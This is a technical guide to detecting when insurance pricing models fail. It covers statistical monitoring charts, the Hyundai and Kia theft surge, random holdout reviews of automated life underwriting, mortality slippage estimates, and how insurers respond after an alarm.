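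Some insurers use a phone app or a device in the car to record how customers drive. These data start arriving on the first day of cover, and drivers brake hard far more often than they crash.

Suppose careful drivers brake hard twice per 100 miles and ordinary drivers four times. Early buyers would then average 2.0 before the advice and 3.2 after it. If the standard deviation across drivers is 3, the average for a sample of 100 new early buyers has a standard error of 0.3, so the rise of 1.2 would be four standard errors. The insurer could know within weeks that a different sort of driver was buying early.

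But hard braking is itself a proxy. Someone who starts commuting through a city will brake more without necessarily becoming more careless, and a phone update that changes how the app measures braking can shift everybody's average overnight. The effect of an update is easy to check, because it would show up among late buyers too. Self-selection is harder to deal with, because if only careful drivers agree to use the app, the data will look reassuring no matter who is buying early.

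### First reports, causes and adjusters' notes

First reports of claims are the earliest direct evidence that a price is wrong. The insurer still has to allow for late reports, and faster reporting or a storm can cause a false alarm.

Splitting the reports by cause can reveal a problem that is too small to stand out in the total. Suppose an insurer expects 1,000 claims for theft, hail and broken glass together, of which 30 are thefts. If thefts double, the total rises to 1,030, an increase of less than one standard deviation, while the theft count rises from 30 to 60, an increase of more than five. But splitting also gives the insurer more counts to watch, each with its own false alarms, and the counts depend on which cause codes claims staff choose. If a manager tells staff to stop using "other", several causes will appear to surge in the same week.

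Adjusters, who investigate and settle claims, also write notes that can show how a loss happened, which claim counts can't. Three notes about thieves starting the same car model without a key would be weak statistical evidence, but a very good reason to call the garage. Notes are misleading when adjusters' attention changes. After a memo about keyless thefts, adjusters will mention them more often even if thefts haven't increased.

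### A challenger fitted to newer data

An insurer can fit a challenger model to newer claims and run it alongside the live model without using it to set prices. Because the challenger depends on claims, it gives warnings later than the other signals, but it can reveal problems in any combination of inputs, including combinations nobody thought to watch.

Three months of the new early-buyer claims would give a challenger model about 360 claims. The standard error of its claim frequency estimate for that group would be about 5% of the estimate, so a 20% disagreement with the live model would be convincing. In a segment with 20 claims, the standard error is 22%. More than a third of the time, the two models would then disagree by more than 20% even if the live model were right.

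To find out how much disagreement is normal, the insurer can fit several models to random samples of its old data and compare their results. It can also run the current model and the challenger on each new quote to see how much business it is about to sell at prices on which the two differ. Agreement is less informative, because neither model has carefulness as an input and a challenger fitted mostly to old claims will repeat the current model's error.

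### Why a monthly 5% test produces false alarms

An insurer will want to check these signals every month. If it applies a separate 5% test to each month's claims, a correct price has a 95% chance of passing each month. The chance of at least one false alarm is 46% within a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 84% within three years.

If the insurer tests all the claims to date each month, instead of only the newest ones, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. A false alarm is still certain eventually if the checks never stop. The insurer could divide the 5% chance it allows for a false alarm among 12 planned checks, but that would leave none for a thirteenth. To keep checking indefinitely, it needs a test designed for continual use.

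### A cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small pieces of evidence and forgets them whenever the total turns favourable to the current price. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. To look for a 20% excess of claims, the insurer gives each month a score:

W = y × ln 1.2 − 0.2 × E

Here y is the number of claims and E the number the model expects by then. The score is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the count is if claims run 20% high, divided by how probable it is if the price is right. The running total is:

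S = max(0, previous S + W)

The insurer raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, here 3. In the next table, the advice to buy early takes effect in month 4, and for simplicity the group grows to 20,000 cars all at once.

| Month | Expected claims | Actual claims | Score W | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 38 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 46 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 40 | 39 | −0.9 | 0 |
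| 4 | 100 | 118 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 123 | +2.4 | 3.9 (alarm) |

With 100 expected claims a month, this chart would take a little over two months on average to detect a true 20% excess. If the price were right, it would raise a false alarm roughly once a decade. A lower threshold would detect the excess sooner but cause more frequent false alarms.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, built such a chart for models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. The analyst chooses the kind of error to look for by changing each prediction p to:

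g = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

A δ above 1 raises every prediction, and a γ below 1 pulls predictions towards 50%. With γ = 1 and δ = 2, which doubles the odds, a 6% prediction becomes 11.3%. To look for a 20% excess, an insurer would set δ to about 1.22.

The software resets the alarm limit at each time point. It simulates thousands of outcomes as if the predictions were right, adds their scores to the simulated totals that haven't yet raised an alarm, and sets the limit so that only a small share of the new totals exceeds it. This keeps the risk of a false alarm steady as the number of policies changes, which would suit an insurer with a growing book.

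In their simulations, Franck and colleagues aimed for one false alarm per 200 time points, and the chart averaged one per 205 to 234. When they introduced an error, the chart took an average of 14 to 43 time points to detect it. They also tested the chart on a model that classified photographs as vehicles or animals. They trained the model without planes or birds and introduced both after 3,500 images, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533.

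None of these data come from insurance, and an insurer should expect longer delays. The simulated predictions ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and the errors were large, such as a doubling of the odds. In the early-buyer example, it took two months of claims from 20,000 cars to raise an alarm. Detection also depends on the direction of the error a chart is set to detect. Of four charts set to detect different errors in the photograph model, two never detected the change.

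### An anytime-valid test

A test is anytime-valid if its chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often anyone checks it. The test works like a bet against the current price. The insurer starts with an imaginary £1 and multiplies its stake each month by e^W, where W is the score used in the chart. If the price is right, that factor averages 1, so the bet is fair. Someone who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. An insurer that raises an alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

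If the insurer starts betting in month 4, its stake grows to £4.54 and then to about £51, so the alarm comes in month 5, as on the chart. If it starts in month 1, the quiet months cut its stake to 21p, and it has only about £10.60 after month 5. The chart avoids this loss by resetting to zero, but after each reset random variation can again build up to an alarm, so the chart will eventually raise a false one.

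*When Your Model Stops Working* describes a test that doesn't require the insurer to choose a starting month or the size of the error:

1. For each new outcome, find its position in the distribution that the model predicted, as a number between 0 and 1. An outcome higher than 90% of that distribution gets 0.9.
2. Rank this number among all the earlier ones and turn the rank into another number between 0 and 1, with a small random adjustment. If nothing has changed, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range.
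3. Divide the range into 100 bins, and bet on each in proportion to how often past results landed there. If the new result lands in a bin with twice its fair share, the payoff eₜ is 2.
4. Update the total stake: Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ), where wₜ = 1/[t(t + 1)]. The small addition wₜ opens a new bet at every step, so some bets always begin close to the change.
5. Raise an alarm when Mₜ reaches 20.

The paper evaluates this test on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 outcomes before a change and 2,500 after it. The table compares the test with two established methods, both run on their software's default settings. Each delay is given as an average number of outcomes.

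| Method | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, partial change that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime-valid test | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN (compares recent data with older data) | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

ADWIN did better on every measure, but its false-alarm rate applies to a stream of this length and could rise on a longer one. Franck and colleagues explain that Page–Hinkley is the machine-learning name for a CUSUM method. The Page–Hinkley result mainly shows the risk of using a chart without setting its threshold for the data.

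The last column is probably the most relevant to a failed proxy, which usually makes the price wrong for only some customers. An insurer could test each suspect segment separately, where the change would be less diluted, but it would then have to divide the 5% among the tests.

The anytime-valid guarantee also assumes that the model's errors follow a stable pattern until a real change occurs. Motor claims rise and fall with the seasons, so a model without a seasonal effect could set off an alarm every winter. The test responds to improvements as well as deterioration, and it can react slowly after a long quiet period because its bets have adapted to the old pattern.

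### Hyundai and Kia

For years, US motor insurers could use past theft losses on a type of car to predict future ones, until thieves changed their behavior. Many American insurers rate a car by a symbol from the data firm Verisk. According to Verisk's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the symbol for damage and theft cover starts from the car's list price, and Verisk then moves it up or down using past losses on that type of car. Verisk's *ISO Symbols* describes the adjustment as annual. Insurers can change or ignore the symbols. An insurer that relied on them was assuming that thieves would keep treating each type of car much as they had before.

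Many Hyundais and Kias lacked an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Hyundai and Kia theft losses* (2021) found that immobilisers were standard on 26% of the two makes' 2015 model lines, against 96% for other makes. Yet in 2019 their recent models had almost the same theft claim frequency as those of other makes. Past losses gave insurers no reason to charge more, because few thieves were exploiting the weakness.

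Then videos on social media showed how to steal the cars. The institute compared theft claims for 2015–19 models without standard immobilisers in the first half of 2021 with the same months of 2019. Claim frequency roughly doubled nationally. It was about 33 times as high in Wisconsin and 16 times as high in Colorado, but only 35% higher in the other states combined. The average cost of a claim hardly changed.

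A later bulletin, the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), dates the start of the rise to mid-2020 and the turning point to July 2023. The most vulnerable cars at times had more than 37 claims per 1,000 car-years, while the average for all makes stayed below three.

The institute published its first figures in December 2021, but the best-known insurer responses came more than a year later. In January 2023, St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Major insurance companies halt new policies for Kias, Hyundais* reported that Progressive's website was automatically refusing Kia and Hyundai owners in the St. Louis area. Thefts of these cars in the city had risen from 273 to 3,958 in a year. Autoblog (2023) reported that State Farm had stopped taking new customers with certain models in some states and that Progressive had raised rates in some areas. Some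 insurers may well have raised prices earlier without announcing it.

An insurer that spots the problem can't always act on it immediately. In Connecticut, new underwriting rules normally can't take effect until 30 days after filing. PropertyCasualty360's *Connecticut Insurance Department Addresses Hyundai and Kia Thefts* (2023) reports that the state told insurers to stop any improperly filed restrictions on Hyundai and Kia cars.

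In early 2023, the manufacturers began installing anti-theft software. Cars that got it had 46% fewer theft claims than cars that didn't, but 50% more vandalism claims, possibly from failed thefts. By December 2024, theft claims on the most vulnerable cars were about 70% below their peak. An insurer that set its 2025 prices from 2022 and 2023 claims could easily have charged these owners too much.

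### Which signal would have come first?

The population stability index, which measures changes in the mix of policies, would have missed the thefts because the same people still owned the same cars. Edited quotes would not have revealed them either, because customers weren't manipulating anything, and driving data would have shown ordinary driving.

The first signal in an insurer's own data would almost certainly have been theft reports, split by make and state. Suppose the normal rate was one theft claim per 1,000 car-years. An insurer with 2,000 of the vulnerable cars in Wisconsin would expect two thefts a year, but at the 2021 rate it would have more than five a month. At the normal rate, three or more thefts in a month would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 months. In the rest of the country, an insurer with 20,000 such cars would need almost three years to detect the 35% rise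 reliably. The national doubling would take about five months to detect, so splitting the reports by state would have saved the most time.

An alert based on all theft claims could have misled the insurer, because catalytic converter thefts were also rising during the pandemic. The Highway Loss Data Institute dealt with this by comparing Hyundai and Kia with other makes. The gap was small in the first half of 2020, grew in the second half, and reached almost 80% in the first half of 2021. The insurer could then have learned from adjusters' notes why these makes stood out.

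A reviewer could also have anticipated the break years ahead, before any claims arrived, by writing down what would break the link between these cars and their low theft losses. The link would break if thieves learned that the cars were easy to steal, and the institute had reported in 2013 that thieves sometimes picked out older Hondas that lacked immobilisers.

When Progressive and State Farm turned away Hyundai and Kia owners, those owners had to ask other insurers for cover, which would eventually have changed the mix of quotes. In early 2023, an insurer that hadn't noticed the thefts might have welcomed the rise in applications from these owners, at prices its better-informed rivals had already abandoned.

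## Checking a random sample of automated decisions by hand

A motor insurer can count stolen cars within weeks, but a life insurer that gives its lowest price to somebody with a failing liver may wait years for the death claim. Many US life insurers therefore test their automated decisions by picking some at random and asking an underwriter to decide again with better medical evidence.

The decisions come from accelerated underwriting, which issues life insurance without medical tests to applicants whom rules or models classify as low risk. The first US programmes began in 2012. According to Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), an average of 59% of applications now qualify for it by age, amount of cover and product, up from 42% in 2021.

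Without blood and urine samples, insurers rely on applicants' answers, prescription records, driving records and sometimes credit data. Most of these are proxies for health. Someone with no prescriptions may be healthy or may avoid doctors, and a blood test could often show which.

### Holdouts and audits

A random holdout is an applicant who qualifies for accelerated underwriting but is picked at random for full underwriting as well. The steps are:

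1. The rules and models process the application, and the insurer records the risk class (the price group) they would offer.
2. A random draw picks some of the applicants who would have got an offer without tests.
3. Those applicants give blood and urine samples and have a medical exam.
4. An underwriter chooses a class using all the evidence, and the insurer records it along with the reason for any change.

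Munich Re's *Random holdouts* recommends drawing the sample only from applicants whom the automated process would have accepted, because a sample drawn earlier would include people who would have had tests anyway. The paper suggests several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year.

In a post-issue audit, the insurer gets a statement from the customer's doctor, or electronic health records, after it has issued the policy. An underwriter then works out which class that evidence supports. The audit doesn't delay the sale, but the insurer is already covering the customer when it finds a mistake.

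Holdouts can miss the people who matter most, because an applicant who has hidden an illness can withdraw when the insurer asks for blood. Swiss Re's *Accelerated Underwriting in Focus* reports withdrawal rates from 10% to well over 30%. Some applicants withdraw only because they dislike needles, and the insurer can't tell which. Lab tests also reveal little about depression, past strokes or many heart conditions.

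Audits are better at finding such histories but worse at finding smokers, since doctors don't always know or record that a patient smokes. They work best for people who see a doctor regularly. Pickett and Holt (2019), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, mention that an applicant may hide a known health problem by putting off seeing a doctor until after applying. A holdout could miss this because there may be no record of the problem when the insurer decides, but a later check might catch it.

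### What the reviews have found

Reviewers can use the gap between the automated decision and the underwriter's to estimate mortality slippage, the extra death claims expected from putting applicants in too favourable a risk class. Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, pooled reviews of more than 33,000 people in 30 programmes for the reinsurer Munich Re and found that underwriters chose the same class as the automated process in 81% of cases. Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* splits that figure by method.

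| | Random holdouts | Post-issue audits |
|---|---|---|
| Same class on review | 77% | 86% |
| Estimated mortality slippage | 12% | 15% |

Audits changed fewer decisions than holdouts did but produced a higher estimate, because the changes were more serious. Holdouts found many differences of a single class. They also found nine times as many people as audits did whom the automated process had put in too expensive a class, which lowers the estimate. Swiss Re warns against counting all of those people, because many would reject a poor offer and buy elsewhere, and it gave them less weight in its own study.

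In the Munich Re data, 40% of the more than 1,400 tobacco users had not disclosed their habit. That is roughly 560 people, or less than 2% of everyone reviewed. The rate of non-disclosure was 1.5 times as high in holdouts as in audits.

Swiss Re's study of over 37,000 reviews from more than 25 insurers also found slippage of about 15%, but individual programmes ranged from around 5% to more than 30%. Programmes that waived tests for over half of eligible applicants had twice the slippage of those that waived them for under 40%. The two studies may share some insurers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

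### From 1,000 reviews to one number

The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. In this invented sample, the middle column compares mortality in the class the underwriter chose with mortality in the class the automated process chose.

| Result of the review | People | Relative mortality | Effect on slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 810 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Should have paid more | 150 | 1.25 | +3.75 points |
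| Should have paid less | 30 | 0.80 | −0.60 points |
| Should have been declined | 10 | 5.00 | +4.00 points |
| All | 1,000 | 1.0715 | +7.15 points |

The average is 1.0715, so slippage is 7.15%. Ten people account for 4 percentage points of it, more than the 150 people who should have paid a higher price.

They also cause most of the uncertainty. The standard deviation of the 1,000 multipliers is 0.41, and dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The true figure could easily be from 4.6% to 9.7%. If next year's sample came out at 10%, the rise would be only about one and a half times its standard error, and the insurer couldn't safely conclude that anything had changed.

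PartnerRe's *The Volatility Effect of Declinable Labs in Small Sample Sizes* found a similar spread by simulation. With the data insurers typically use now, groups of 1,000 policies contained a median of nine people whom lab tests would have ruled out. One group in ten had five or fewer, and one in ten had 13 or more.

A larger sample won't correct for withdrawals. Suppose the insurer had picked 1,111 people to get its 1,000 completed reviews, and ten of the 111 who withdrew were hiding a condition that would have led the insurer to decline them. If the other 101 were in the right class, slippage among all 1,111 would be 10.0%. Those ten would probably have bought policies if nobody had asked them for a blood sample. An insurer should report withdrawals next to its slippage figure, and could try to get health records for some of the people who withdrew.

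### How bad is a missed decline?

The multiplier of 5 is an industry convention, since insurers rarely learn what happens to applicants they turn away.

The reinsurer PartnerRe tried to measure this in *Surprise Findings* (2026) by linking lab results from life insurance applicants between 2001 and 2018 to a US government file of deaths. The file misses many deaths, so the study compares people with extreme results to people with ordinary results in the same data. This works if deaths are equally likely to be missing from both groups, and PartnerRe found no material bias by age, sex or smoking. The results were broadly consistent with its earlier average of 550%, or 5.5 times ordinary mortality, but individual conditions differed a lot.

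The timing of the excess mortality also differed. According to PartnerRe's *Surprise Findings*, applicants with a very high level of the liver enzyme GGT had more than 18 times the ordinary mortality in the first year, and the excess then shrank. For applicants with a body mass index of 50 or more, mortality stayed near five times the ordinary level throughout. A single multiplier hides this difference, which matters most for short policies. PartnerRe's *Decline Mortality* puts the overall effect at anywhere from 4 to 8.5 times or more, depending on the customer's sex and the type of policy. In the invented sample, raising the multiplier from 4 to 8.5 would raise slippage from 6.15% to 10.65% with the same underwriting decisions.

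Mortality is also unknown for people whom the automated process declines but full underwriting would have accepted. The usual calculation leaves them out. *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates* (Hu and Pickett, 2026), written for the reinsurer RGA, shows how much this can matter.

Suppose the automated process misses ten declines but finds ten others that full underwriting would have missed. If those ten extra people are as risky as other declined applicants, each process lets through ten bad risks, and the 4 points of slippage from missed declines disappear. If they are no riskier than average, declining them gains nothing and the 4 points remain. In earlier studies, Hu and Pickett applied both assumptions and reported the result as a range. Which assumption is right has become more important as insurers add health records to accelerated underwriting, because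 those records can reveal illnesses that a blood test doesn't.

Hu and Pickett also separate missed declines from errors between classes. A missed decline adds a customer whom full underwriting would have rejected, so more of the insurer's customers die. Putting an acceptable customer in too cheap a class doesn't change who dies, but the insurer collects too little premium. An insurer can fix errors between classes by tightening the rules for its cheapest classes, but this doesn't reduce missed declines.

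Percentages can also hide what the errors cost. Hu and Kocisak (2026), in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, calculate this cost as the present value of the extra death benefits an insurer expects to pay. In their example, giving a 35-year-old man who doesn't use tobacco the best class when he belongs in the standard one costs the insurer $69 on a 20-year policy for $250,000. The same error would cost far more for an older customer with a larger policy.

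They argue that the measure should depend on the purpose of the programme. If an insurer waives tests only to save money, it should compare the slippage in dollars with the amount saved on tests. For instance, if expected claims average $2,000 a policy in present value, slippage of 7.15% costs $143, which is more than a $100 saving on tests. If waiving tests brings in more customers, a percentage is more useful, because the insurer can compare it with its profit margin on the extra sales.

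### Have deaths confirmed the estimates?

No one has yet confirmed the slippage estimates against actual deaths. In April 2026, PartnerRe wrote that credible direct measurements were still "many years away". Seeman and Herzog also note that their estimates do not come from claims.

Part of the reason is that few customers have died, since most programmes started in 2017 or 2018 and favour young, healthy people. An insurer needs about 290 expected deaths to detect slippage of 15%, by the formula used earlier for motor claims. With 50,000 policies and one death per 1,000 policies a year, reaching that number takes nearly six years. Detecting slippage of 7.15% would take about 25 years.

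Records are the other obstacle. Swiss Re reports that some insurers still struggle to identify which of their policies went through accelerated underwriting, and the pandemic distorted several years of mortality data. A large industry study may not resolve the question either. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute's *2018-24 Individual Life Mortality Experience Study Data Request* (2025) asks whether the insurer collected fluid for each policy, but covers the move to accelerated underwriting only at company level. Some applicants may have skipped fluid tests under the old rules because they were young or wanted little cover, so a policy issued without a fluid test did not necessarily go through accelerated underwriting.

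The few early comparisons with deaths are hard to interpret. In preliminary results from the Society of Actuaries' *Company Practice Survey of Individual Life Insurance Accelerated Underwriting* (2019), nine insurers reported how mortality compared with their assumptions. Six had higher mortality than assumed on policies where they waived tests, but eight did on policies where they didn't waive them. That suggests the assumptions were too optimistic in general as much as it suggests slippage from waiving tests.

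Insurers still seem right to act on the reviews, because they usually fix the price of a 20-year policy long before death claims could show that it is wrong. But 21% of the insurers that answered Gen Re's question on pricing did not allow for slippage in their prices.

### Finding the variable behind the errors

A slippage figure doesn't identify a failed proxy. For that, the insurer has to compare the errors with the model's inputs.

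Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in the invented sample had no prescription history, and the model counted this in their favour. If six of the ten missed declines are among those 200, their rate is 3%, against 0.5% for everyone else. If missed declines were unrelated to prescription history, six or more would fall in that group less than once in 100 samples. The insurer therefore has good evidence, without waiting for death claims, that an empty record often means a person hasn't seen a doctor rather than that they are healthy. An analyst who had searched 50 inputs for the worst one would need stronger evidence.

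Recording the reason for each changed decision makes this search much easier. In Swiss Re's data, height and weight accounted for about a quarter of all changed decisions but only 2.3 points of slippage. Substance abuse was the eighth most common reason but the fourth most costly, because an underwriter who found it would often have declined the application. An insurer that recorded only the two classes would know that it had missed some declines, but not what to look for. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* criticizes some insurers for putting applicants through the tests without a process for turning the results into better rules.

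Reviewers also have to use different evidence from that used in the decision. If an insurer adds electronic health records to its model and then audits the model with the same records, the audit will miss any illness missing from those records, just as the model did. Blood tests on a few random holdouts would still catch some of those cases.

### Is full underwriting the right yardstick?

All of these estimates treat the underwriter's decision as correct. Hu, Pickett and Waas (2025) defend this in *Assessing Mortality Impact of Digital Underwriting Evidence* by arguing that several decades of deaths support the mortality assumed for each fully underwritten class. This is good evidence about class averages, but weaker evidence about whether two underwriters would put the same person in the same class.

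The best-known evidence on that question comes from another kind of insurance decision. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an experiment in which underwriters at an insurance company independently priced the same realistic cases. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. Executives expected a typical gap of about 10%, but the median was 55%. With a gap that size, one underwriter might quote $9,500 and another $16,700 for the same customer.

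Life underwriters probably disagree less, because they choose from a handful of classes and follow a detailed manual. But even modest disagreement can distort the slippage estimate. Many accelerated customers are already in the best class, so a reviewer's mistake can only move them to a worse one. If reviewers wrongly moved 40 of the 1,000 people to a class with 25% higher mortality, they would overstate slippage by one percentage point.

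Swiss Re also objects that full underwriting considers only medical evidence. If a credit score predicts deaths for reasons that no blood test shows, a model that uses it may correctly offer a low price to someone the underwriter would charge more. The review will count that price as the model's error. Holdouts can therefore show that an input is a poor substitute for medical evidence, but not that it fails to predict deaths.

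### Blind double review

An insurer can measure disagreement between underwriters by having two of them independently review some of the same files. Neither should know the other's decision or the model's. Ideally, they also shouldn't know which files came from the automated process, so the insurer can mix in some ordinary applications.

Suppose a second underwriter reviews 200 of the 1,000 files, picked at random, and chooses a different class from the first in 24 of them. Two underwriters disagree about 12% of the time, with a standard error of 2.3 points, while the model and the first underwriter disagree 19% of the time. Replacing the model with another underwriter would lower the disagreement rate by only about 7 points.

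Every missed decline also merits a second opinion, since each adds 0.4 points to slippage. If the second underwriter would have accepted three of the ten in their original class, the estimate could be as much as 1.2 points too high. Reviewing only the declines would bias the result downwards, though, because the second underwriter couldn't find any declines that the first one missed. The random 200 files provide some protection against this.

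Two underwriters can agree and both be wrong. If their manual overstates the danger of a condition, they will make the same mistake, and double review will show perfect agreement.

### People who follow the model, and people who overrule it

Reviewers need to be blind to the model's decision because people tend to go along with a computer's answer. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model on six medical cases. The researchers planted errors in three of the six answers given to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial was small and the doctors weren't underwriters, but an underwriter who sees "best class" at the top of a file faces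 a similar temptation to agree.

Audits may have the opposite bias. Munich Re notes that insurers usually design them to look for concealment or reasons to make a decision less favourable, so an underwriter following those instructions won't spend much time looking for customers who paid too much.

Underwriters also overrule models in everyday work, and it isn't obvious that they should. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied 15 firms that had introduced a hiring test. Workers left sooner when they were hired by managers who overruled the test more often. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, looked at a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told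 them about the fault.

A single override is weak evidence that the automated decision was wrong, but many overrides with something in common can point to a bad variable. An insurer can look for these patterns if it logs the model's recommendation and inputs, the underwriter's decision, and the reason for the change.

Suppose a life insurer's model learned years ago that people taking semaglutide usually had diabetes. Doctors now also prescribe the drug for weight loss. In a log of 4,000 recommendations, underwriters overrule 60 of the 200 that involve the drug (30%) and 140 of the other 3,800 (under 4%). Their most common reason is "no diabetes". The underwriters have noticed that taking the drug is no longer a reliable proxy for having the disease.

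The log doesn't show that the underwriters chose the right price, since people who take the drug for weight loss may have other health problems. The underwriters may also have been copying each other, or giving in to an agent who wanted a cheaper quote. A blind review of some overruled and some accepted recommendations would help distinguish between these explanations.

A low override rate is hard to interpret because it could mean that the model is accurate or that nobody is checking it. Policies that a computer issues without human involvement never produce an override, so the insurer still needs to check a random sample of those.

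### Commercial property and liability

An insurer that covers small shops automatically could copy the life insurers' method by sending a surveyor to a few hundred shops chosen at random. This would work well for checking facts. If the model's input is "sprinklers: yes" but the surveyor finds the water supply shut off, the error is clear, and the insurer can discover it before a fire.

Estimating how those errors affect expected claims is harder. Life insurers can base the relative mortality of each class on decades of death records, but a liability insurer has no comparable data for a warehouse with careless managers. Its underwriters may disagree about the right premium by as much as those in Kahneman's experiment did. If they do, a single second opinion is a poor check on the price, and the insurer would do better to average several independent opinions.

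Small samples are also a bigger problem than in life insurance. If 1% of automated acceptances contain a serious hazard, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none, and an insurer would need to review about 300 to be 95% sure of finding at least one. In life insurance, an applicant who should have been declined might be five times as likely to die, but the policy still pays a fixed sum. A missed chemical store could cause a loss hundreds of times the average, so the slippage estimate would depend almost entirely on one or two files. An insurer may be better off adding targeted inspections of its largest sites, as long as it keeps those results separate from the random sample.

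Most commercial policies last a year, so the insurer can correct a mistaken price at the next renewal, while a life insurer may have to honour one for decades. Finding an error is therefore worth less to a commercial insurer. Random checks are probably still worth the money for a large factory, where an engineer's visit costs little compared with the premium, but for a corner shop paying a few hundred dollars a year, the insurer might have to settle for photographs or a phone call.

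## What to do after an alarm, and what regulators require

After an alarm, the insurer has to find its cause, choose a response and get a new price to its customers. The last step takes the longest when policies are annual.

### Checking the data first

Data errors are the easiest explanation to test, and they can produce the same claims pattern as a failed proxy. Suppose a software update starts recording the date of the renewal letter as the purchase date. Insurers send those letters about three weeks before renewal, so 12,000 ordinary drivers who renew automatically now count as early buyers and get the discount. The group makes 1,440 claims against 1,200 expected, as in the early-buyer example, but customers haven't changed their habits. The insurer should fix the software and leave the relativity unchanged.

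An analyst can catch this by comparing recorded dates with payment receipts. If 60% of the group were mislabelled, five files picked at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one mislabelled file. The analyst should also check the policy and claim totals against the company's accounts, and list every change to systems, row formats, claims reporting and vendors' scores in the months before the alarm. This should take days rather than weeks.

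### Separating inflation from a failing variable

General claims inflation raises the A/E in every segment, while a failing variable raises it only in some. Suppose repair bills rise by 10% for everyone in the year after the advice to buy early. Measured by cost, the A/E is 1.32 for early buyers and 1.10 for everyone else. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.20, the part due to the purchase date. Measured by claim counts, the A/E for early buyers is 1.20 without any adjustment, because more expensive repairs don't change the number of crashes.

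The ratio is less certain than either figure suggests. Based on claim counts, its standard error is about 0.035 after a full year but about 0.09 after seven weeks. Inflation can also vary by type of car. If prices for electric car parts rose fastest and early buyers owned more electric cars, the purchase date would appear to be failing when the problem was the type of car. Splitting both groups by type of car would show this.

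### Choosing a response

| Response | Evidence that supports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The excess could be chance, and no known event has broken the link | Undercharging continues if the alarm was right |
| Shift every price | The A/E is about equally high in all segments | If the error was in one segment, everyone else overpays |
| Refit | The error is in particular segments, with enough recent claims to set new relativities | Other prices move too, partly by chance |
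| Remove the variable | On claims since the change, its relativity is close to 1 | If it still predicts claims, low-risk customers lose a deserved discount |
| Refer cases to an underwriter | The group is small or each policy is expensive, and better evidence is available | Staff time and slower quotes |

Whether to wait for more data depends partly on what the insurer knew before the alarm. Suppose one in ten groups like this has a 20% excess. Out of every 100 groups, a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate will flag eight of the ten with the excess and four or five of the 90 without it, so 36% of its alarms will be false. If the insurer has just seen comparison sites tell everyone to buy early, it might put the chance of a real excess at one in two before looking at any claims. Then only about 6% of alarms would be false, and waiting would be hard to justify.

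Acting on a false alarm also costs money. If the insurer raised the early buyers' price by 20% when they were still all careful drivers, and a fifth of them left, it would lose about £410,000 a year in premiums.

Shifting every price is quick and is the right response to inflation, but it would still leave the early-buyer group about £606,000 a year short.

A refit can be narrower than people often assume. The modeller can keep the old predictions μ̂ and estimate a single correction δ for early buyers:

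ln μ = ln μ̂ + δ × (1 for an early buyer, 0 otherwise)

In a Poisson model, the best-fitting δ is the logarithm of the group's ratio of actual to expected claims (A/E), here ln 1.20. This raises the group's relativity from 0.75 to 0.90 and leaves all other prices unchanged. A full refit could also pick up changes elsewhere, but it would move every relativity a little. If the insurer refitted on each quarter's claims alone, random variation in claims would move the early-buyer price by about 5% up or down every three months, and customers would notice.

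The corrected price may not stay accurate either. If half of the 8,000 careful drivers left because of the increase, the remaining early buyers would have a claim frequency of 7.5%, above the 7.2% used to set their new price.

Removing the purchase date would be premature on these figures. Early buyers made 1,440 claims, but would have made 1,600 at the late buyers' rate, a gap of four standard deviations, so they still deserve a discount of about 10%. Without it, careful drivers would pay 31% more than before, and many would leave. A better option would be to drop the discount only on comparison sites, where early buyers claim at 8%, the same rate as everyone else. In the invented book, no careful driver would then pay more, though the fix would last only until customers in other channels heard the advice.

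Referring early buyers to an underwriter makes little sense. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing 20,000 policies would occupy about four people full-time, and they couldn't tell from a file whether someone drives carefully.

A life insurer has a stronger case for referral. In the earlier sample of 1,000 reviews, six of the ten missed declines were among the 200 people with no prescription history. Testing all 200 at $100 each would cost $20,000. Missing those six people added 2.4 percentage points to slippage, or about $48,000 if expected claims average $2,000 a policy. Some healthy applicants would go elsewhere to avoid the needle, which would reduce the saving.

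### From the alarm to the last renewal

An insurer generally can't raise the price of an annual policy before renewal, so if it sells policies evenly through the year, a new price takes 12 months to reach the last customer.

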